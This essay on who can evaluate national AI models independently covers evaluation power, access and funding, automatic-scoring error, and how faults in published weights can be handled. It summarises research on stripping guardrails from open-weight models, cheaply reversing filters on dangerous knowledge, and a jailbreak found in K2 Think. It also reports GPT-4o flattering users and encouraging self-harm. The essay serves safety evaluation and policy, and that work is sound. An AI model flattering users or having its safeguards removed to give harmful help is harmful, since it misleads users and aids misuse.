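Permission to test is one of several things an evaluator needs. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (November 2026) set out a framework for analysing the others. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and money. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and they need an institution that will last long enough to test the model's next version.

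The framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what evaluators test, which harms count and how they score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and models the test depends on. Access means the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long an evaluator may use them and whether the provider can withdraw them. Adequacy covers both technical rigour and fit with local conditions, so a rigorous test translated from English may still miss scams common in Nairobi. Independence is the ability to choose a target, test it, publish the findings and carry on without anyone's approval.

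Combining the two parts of power gives four arrangements.

| | Evaluator controls the resources, at least partly | Others control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator designs the test | Constrained independence, limited mainly by money | Dependent innovation |
| Others design most of the test | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The help an evaluator needs depends on this distinction. A larger grant could let an evaluator with constrained independence do more, but an evaluator in an extractive collaboration might receive more computing power and still have no say in what the test is for.

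Adan and colleagues also draw on AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 that sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. Evaluators must at least be able to query the model freely, and ideally can examine its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and refine their tests, enough time to be thorough, freedom over the scope, methods and presentation of results, and a transparent method. Published weights give evaluators more access than the standard requires. They also end the developer's control over methods and findings, unless the licence restricts what testers may do, but testers still need to find the computing power and time themselves.

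Adan and colleagues criticise AEF-1 for not addressing whether an evaluator in, say, Kampala could obtain the resources needed for an evaluation, although it can be used to judge a completed one. They add that most organisations that have drafted such standards already had the means to meet them.

### Twelve African projects

To apply the framework, Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified each project from public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They gave no numerical scores because they thought scores would suggest more precision than the documents allowed.

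Only two of the 12 projects were highly independent, and both controlled their own design and resources. Five designed their own work, but three of them relied on resources that others controlled and two ran no models. Four were extractive collaborations. The remaining project, by the South African company Lelapa AI, was mixed because it had venture funding but used free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw. All 12 ran on time-limited resources. None documents access to a company's model before its release, so any faults they found in such models came too late to affect the decision to release them.

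Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, achieved high independence in a narrow project to find out how much recorded speech a computer needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Sunbird selected the recordings, trained its own models on 270 hours of audio, tested them on 6,910 samples and released the models openly. About 20 hours of processor time were paid for by a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, which had no say in the design. No company could have stopped the work by withdrawing a service, but Sunbird needs a new grant to continue.

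AfroBench is much broader but depends more on outside support. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, combined 22 datasets into a benchmark of 15 tasks in 64 African languages, the widest coverage so far. Google Cloud and OpenAI credits paid for the computing, and Masakhane has to apply for more when they run out. Masakhane published its results without interference and made a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. Many of the tasks began as English datasets, so a low score may partly reflect a poor fit between the test and the language.

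If AfroBench tested only open-weight models, it would no longer need OpenAI's permission or credits, but it would still need access to computers. The second project with high independence suggests that this access need not be expensive. Researchers at two South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages for testing whether models recognise positive and negative opinions. They had no outside funding, so they used university computers and paid for some cloud services themselves. Their main constraint was a shortage of people to label the tweets, as they relied on volunteers.

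A study of fetal ultrasound shows that expertise and institutional capacity can be bigger obstacles than hardware. Hospitals in five African countries contributed scans from 120 patients, while researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did all the analysis. They trained their model on a single standard graphics card. Adan and colleagues attribute this division of work to differences in expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

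These projects are weak evidence about national models. The sample is not representative because it includes only projects that left enough public documents. Most measured how useful a system was in areas such as medicine and speech recognition. Few dealt with dangerous capabilities, and hardly any involved a state-sponsored model. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. This objection does not undermine the finding that control over the design alone never got a project beyond partial independence.

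Still, the pattern fits some tests of European national models. Devinney and colleagues studied bias in GPT-SW3, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed Apertus's training data. Both groups designed their own work but used computers from the models' builders. In the framework's terms, both projects look closer to dependent innovation than to full independence, although Sweden and Switzerland are rich countries and the models' weights were public. The ETH Zurich audit of K2 Think needed much less computing power.

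### Joint tests by state institutes

The main forum where states test models together is what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Switzerland, whose government is behind Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates, whose government is behind Falcon and K2 Think, do not belong to it. Sweden takes part only through the EU.

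Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in the network's three published joint exercises. The first, a pilot in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and harmful answers in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so all three times.

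Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs in any exercise. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff judged answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran these on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya's state tester has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power.

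Both models in the multilingual tests, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, were open-weight, so Kenya needed nobody's permission to run them. Gemma takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single large graphics processor. Yet Kenya worked on answers that Singapore had generated. It may have agreed to this to save effort, and Canada, a rich country, had much the same role. The documents do not show whether either institute could have run the tests alone, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of the other participants. But the case shows that even a state institute with access to the weights may end up analysing a test that another institute ran.

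The Kenyan contribution was still valuable. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave a disclaimer followed by part of a harmful instruction.

Because testers have thousands of answers to judge, they usually have another AI model score them first and then ask people to check the scores. In the third exercise, automatic scores differed from human scores on between 15 and 41 percent of answers, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

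Errors of this size can hide most of the difference between two models. Suppose that a scorer misjudges any answer with probability $e$, whether the answer is harmful or harmless. If the true share of harmful answers is $h$, the scorer will on average report

$$\tilde h=h(1-e)+(1-h)e=e+(1-2e)\,h$$

If one model gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time and another 25 percent, a scorer with an error rate of 15 percent would report about 19 and 33 percent. With an error rate of 41 percent, it would report about 42 and 46 percent. Both models would then look dangerous, and the 20-point gap between them would shrink to less than four points. Real scorers may err more in one direction than the other, which would distort the results differently.

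Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring tools worked worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tools. They do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and one result counts against that explanation. In the second exercise, the scorer disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, although Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Telugu came next at 15 percent. Whatever the cause, a small country needs someone who reads the language well to check the scores. The third exercise covered Telugu and Hindi, but there was no Indian institute among the members.

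This is a reason to prefer domestic testers for national models, and a problem for international rankings that rely on automatic scoring. The Apertus developers found by questioning their model manually that it refused fewer weapons requests in Serbian.

### Computers, people and time

The computing power needed to run a national model varies widely. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with $N$ billion weights needs about $2N$ gigabytes of memory, plus more for the text it is processing.

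| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| K2 Think | 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| K2 Horizon, largest version | 375 billion | 750 GB | 10 |

A university department could probably manage the first three. Compressing K2 Horizon to one byte per weight would halve the memory it needs, but it would still require five such processors, more than many small groups can obtain. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. Each useful result also costs more in a language that models handle poorly.

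Some tests include work that takes more computing than running the model. Indexing Apertus's training data took roughly 1,500 times as much processor time as Sunbird's whole project, though the two used different hardware.

Testing for the most serious dangers requires skilled people, who are harder to find than processors. A language department can download a model for free and get a larger cloud grant, but still lack a chemist who can tell whether a weapon recipe works. Even a research group with the right skills may publish a careful study of one version, then have no money or reason to repeat it when the developer releases the next version six months later.

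Adan and colleagues found no African evaluator that combines dedicated computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Lasting support is also scarce well beyond Africa. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic money for outside evaluation as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. That fund would presumably be spent mostly on testing models like theirs. Testing each new Falcon or Apertus model would need other funding, and the governments that pay for these models have the clearest interest in providing it.

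## What can be done about a fault in published weights

Whoever tests a national model will sometimes find a fault in it. How the developer can respond depends mainly on whether other people already have the weights.

### Two paths from discovery to repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company had no way to recall.

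A developer that hosts its model can also add a filter, close the accounts of people who misuse it, or withdraw it altogether. After the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which criticises the order. An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users around the world that will be hard to repair. Palantir, an American defence contractor, responded by advising customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate". Many governments likewise sponsor a national model so that no foreign ministry can switch it off, but if they publish the weights, they lose the ability to switch it off themselves.

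A developer that has published its weights can only release a corrected version and ask people to switch to it. The old file stays on people's computers, in compressed copies, and inside the models that others have built from it. Taking down the original download page makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. The developer may not know whom to warn, because open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification in different countries.

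Releasing a corrected version can fix many faults that harm the model's own users, but hardly any that attackers find useful. A hospital whose chatbot recommends wrong doses will install the corrected version once it hears about the problem. Someone who uses the model to plan an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

### How easily guardrails come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, provides the broadest recent evidence on guardrails. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with about 8 billion weights or fewer, and searched for the settings that did the most damage to each model's guardrails. They counted a result only if the model kept at least nine tenths of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder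 version of the MMLU knowledge test. This condition excludes models that tampering has damaged so badly that they would be little use to an attacker, even with their guardrails gone. Without it, one Qwen model's score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

The researchers scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored about as high in brief tests.

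Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had protected against tampering. The most successful protection lowered the worst score by only 0.12, and it cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 percent even before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protective methods. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

Training on harmless material weakened the guardrails too. An agency that adapts a national model to its own documents could therefore unintentionally make it less safe, and would need to test it again.

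The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models it tested as among the most popular open-weight models. The sample is less varied than that suggests because it includes several versions of the same models. It includes no national model, although K2 Think and many others build on the Qwen family. The scores measure how convincing an answer is, not whether its instructions would work. The study is therefore strong evidence that guardrails can be removed, but it provides only weak evidence of how dangerous these particular models become without them.

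### Why ability should be tested first

In the formula $h=wu$, a refusal test after release estimates only $w$, the share of harmful requests that the original model answers. An attacker can raise $w$ to nearly 1, so the result is of little use for judging deliberate misuse. Training largely determines $u$, the uplift those answers provide. If $u$ is worryingly high before release, the developer can still keep the weights private.

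The timing can be put into a formula as well. Suppose that a test has a probability $p$ of revealing a serious danger, that publication would then cause harm $H$, and that people who learn of the danger can still prevent a share $r$ of that harm. Leaving aside the cost of the test and the benefits of publication, the test is worth about

$$V=p\,r\,H$$

Before release, $r$ can be 1, because the developer can decide not to publish. After release, $r$ is close to zero for deliberate misuse, because attackers can keep the old copy. The same test on the same file would therefore be much less useful a week after release than before it. For a hosted model, $r$ stays fairly high after release, so late tests lose less of their value.

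Refusal tests are still useful for a service like the TAMM app, whose users get the model with its guardrails in place. For the weights themselves, testers need to measure what an altered copy can do, as the Apertus developers did with stripped copies, and ideally what it can do after retraining on dangerous subjects.

### Reporting faults and sending out repairs

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI systems. Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a finder usually reports a flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it, and then publishes the details. They also proposed legal protection for finders, meaning that the developer promises not to sue or ban testers who act in good faith.

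Testers of hosted models most need protection for safety testing, because the provider can close their accounts. Nobody can lock out a tester who has downloaded the weights, but a licence or acceptable use policy may forbid generating the harmful material that a test has to produce. The developer of a national model could solve this by adding an exception for safety testing.

The waiting period before details are released is harder to apply to published weights. In ordinary software it works because most users install the repair before the details come out. With weights, the details stay useful to anyone who keeps an old copy, and attackers learn which version to keep when a repair is announced. For faults that could help with weapons, testers might do better to announce how serious the fault is and give the working details only to the developer, to hosting companies and to people who have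 built on the model. Outsiders could then no longer repeat the test, and their ability to do so was one of the main arguments for relying on them.

Disclosing a fault also requires someone to receive the report. The Apertus developers have a public page for reporting harmful answers, but AI Sweden has said it lacks the resources to support GPT-SW3.

Apertus 1.5 partly solves the problem of reaching users. Xu and colleagues use its download gate to send updates to those who deploy the model, so a bank or ministry that registered could learn of a fault within hours. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets people pass on copies, and anyone who gets one that way never goes through the gate. Like any new version, an update helps only people who want the fault fixed.

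As part of full openness, Xu and colleagues also published the models as they stood after each main stage of training, under the same access conditions, so that others can study how they developed. These earlier versions include base models from before the developers trained them to behave as assistants. These less guarded models would remain available by design even if every user installed the newest chatbot.

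A developer can get some of the advantages of hosting by offering the model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for about 11 days. If MBZUAI had done the same with K2 Think for a month, the jailbreak found on the first day and the audit of its mathematics scores would have come while MBZUAI could still change the weights. Neither finding required a copy of the weights, but tests with the guardrails removed do, so chosen testers would still need access to them during that month.

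### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier to select which to keep. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

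The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar advantage in smaller models. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the most precise kind of filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training.

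This is a real improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the tokens the model was trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could now reverse the filter for less than $100. It adds that this estimate assumes the attacker has a suitable set of texts and the skill to use it, which some attackers lack.

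Their own experiments, which AISI took part in, tested models that learn patterns in proteins and that biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the largest model clearly worse at such predictions for viruses but barely changed its predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing time for this, which is encouraging, but even the largest took no more than 20 hours on one processor.

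Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering. Their method matters for national models because Martin Jaggi is one of the leads of Apertus. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Ordinary training repeatedly changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the model's prediction error $\ell$. Glarou and Jaggi did this with the filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

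$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{removed}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of an ordinary step and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. In their smallest model, with 113 million weights, this tripled the amount of retraining needed to undo the effects of filtering. In the largest, with about 1 billion, it multiplied it by 20.

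| Study | Knowledge kept out | Largest model | Effort to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens; under $100, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion weights | 2.1 million tokens, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone |

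The factor of 20 is less impressive in absolute terms. By the rule of thumb $C\approx 6ND$, training a model of that size on 2.1 million tokens takes about $1.3\times10^{16}$ calculations, which the processors assumed by Maiwald and colleagues would finish in under a minute. The suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one at medical questions even after a longer attack, so matching the original on medical text did not restore everything. It also lost more of its knowledge of biology than the filtered model did. The factor has grown with every increase in model size so far, but nobody has shown that it continues to grow up to the 70 billion weights of the larger Apertus.

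Filtering has other limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, and every defence failed when the researchers combined such prompts with retraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right documents may need less help from a model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for toxic language or very narrow topics. Filtering failed in one test on gpt-oss. It may also work poorly for hacking, because network defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

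National models raise two more difficulties. A filter has to work in every language the model learns from, and Apertus learns from more than a thousand. A fully open project would also normally publish its filter and the names of the web collections it used. Anyone could then run the filter on those collections and keep the documents it removes, which would be ideal for retraining the model. The developers could keep the filter private, but then outsiders could not check how well it worked.

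For Apertus, filtering would probably mean training a new base model, since version 1.5 inherits whatever 1.0 learned. That is expensive, so the best time to decide on filtering is when a government first pays for a model.

### Developers' own tests and the duties of hosts

In CTC Sentinel in July 2026, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism proposed that before developers publish the weights of an advanced model, they try to remove its guardrails and publish the results. If the guardrails can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thought the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. He considered the request modest because a competent team could do the work in a few weeks.

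In the Waterloo study, Hossain and colleagues were able to remove the guardrails from every model they tried, so the result of the first half of the test is nearly always predictable. A developer who reports only that the guardrails came off adds little. The useful result is how capable the altered model is, so a publication rule should require developers to report that as well. Even then, publishing a bad result doesn't guarantee a delay. MBZUAI released K2 Think V2 despite a risk it had itself labelled "critical".

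Hadley hopes that developers will eventually build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it destroys the model's abilities. He acknowledges that no open-weight developer has convincingly shown this in public. The failed protections in the Waterloo study suggest that developers will not achieve this soon.

He also wants duties for the companies between developers and users, such as the websites that distribute weights and the inference providers that run models for customers. Inference providers could check customers who run stripped models on a large scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, likewise says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

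These duties would work best for large models. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, so most users need a provider, which could notice a stripped copy and refuse to run it. Hadley warns that this is a practical obstacle and not a safety feature, since a provider in a permissive country could offer the stripped model to anyone with an account. The duties would achieve much less for small models. Falcon 3 runs on a laptop, and removing it from a website would stop only people who had not yet downloaded it. Fortunately, the models that are easiest to run in private are mostly the less capable ones.

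### Legal limits on distribution

Governments could also restrict publication by law. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban would be hard to implement because people can copy the files in minutes. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

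An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. In the United States, such rules might also conflict with freedom of speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes export controls on models and cites the encryption cases of the 1990s, which helped establish that code is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

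A ban would be especially awkward for countries with national models, which often exist mainly to give people at home a system they can run and change. On 23 July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, backed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that many regulatory frameworks don't yet treat open-weight models differently from others. The EU's AI Act is an exception, but it exempts open-source developers from some duties instead of adding new ones.

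A legal duty to test seems more promising than a ban. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes treating the risks of Chinese models like those of any others and making safety testing mandatory. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. If the duty applies before publication, the weights of a model that fails can still be withheld. A government that finances its own model could impose such a duty through the funding contract, without a new law.

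### When a late finding is good enough

Supporters of open release can reply that a late finding is still useful. Developers can use it to improve the next version, as perhaps happened when MBZUAI cleaned the training data for K2 Think V2. A hospital or ministry can take it into account before adopting a model, and regulators can learn what to look for elsewhere. Sirisha Rambhatla, who co-led the Waterloo study, still calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability". Her team could study the removal of guardrails so thoroughly because it had the weights.

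The reply also holds that a weak model does little harm even if nobody can recall it. This is right for most national models so far. Let $u$ be the uplift that an altered copy gives in some dangerous subject, and $u_0$ the uplift available from the best model that attackers can already download. An attacker will use whichever is better, so publishing the new model raises the available uplift by

$$\Delta=\max(0,\;u-u_0)$$

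For GPT-SW3, $\Delta$ was probably zero in every subject that could lead to mass casualties, because stronger models were already available. Recalling it would have prevented almost no harm in those subjects. A recall would also have prevented almost no low-skill misuse, such as writing propaganda, because a weak model may do some harm there but attackers have plenty of substitutes.

The reply no longer holds once an altered copy can take a moderately skilled person through a step of a grave attack that neither public sources nor models already in circulation could provide. After that, testers who find the danger late are finding one that the release created and nobody can remove. The limit differs by subject, so a model can be harmless in chemistry but past the limit in hacking. Kimi K3 appears to have passed it for attacks on small, poorly defended networks, since it completed a simulated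 attack that GLM-5.2 never completed.

A comparison with $u_0$ alone would let the total risk grow in small steps. A government would therefore also need an absolute limit, such as no useful help with a weapon beyond what a competent search would find.

Apertus 1.5 seems to be below both limits in the subjects its testers reported on, though few details of the weapons tests are public. K2 Horizon is far more capable, and it is harder to place against those limits because there is no public outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. If such an evaluation now found a serious danger, MBZUAI could apply the lesson only to its next model.
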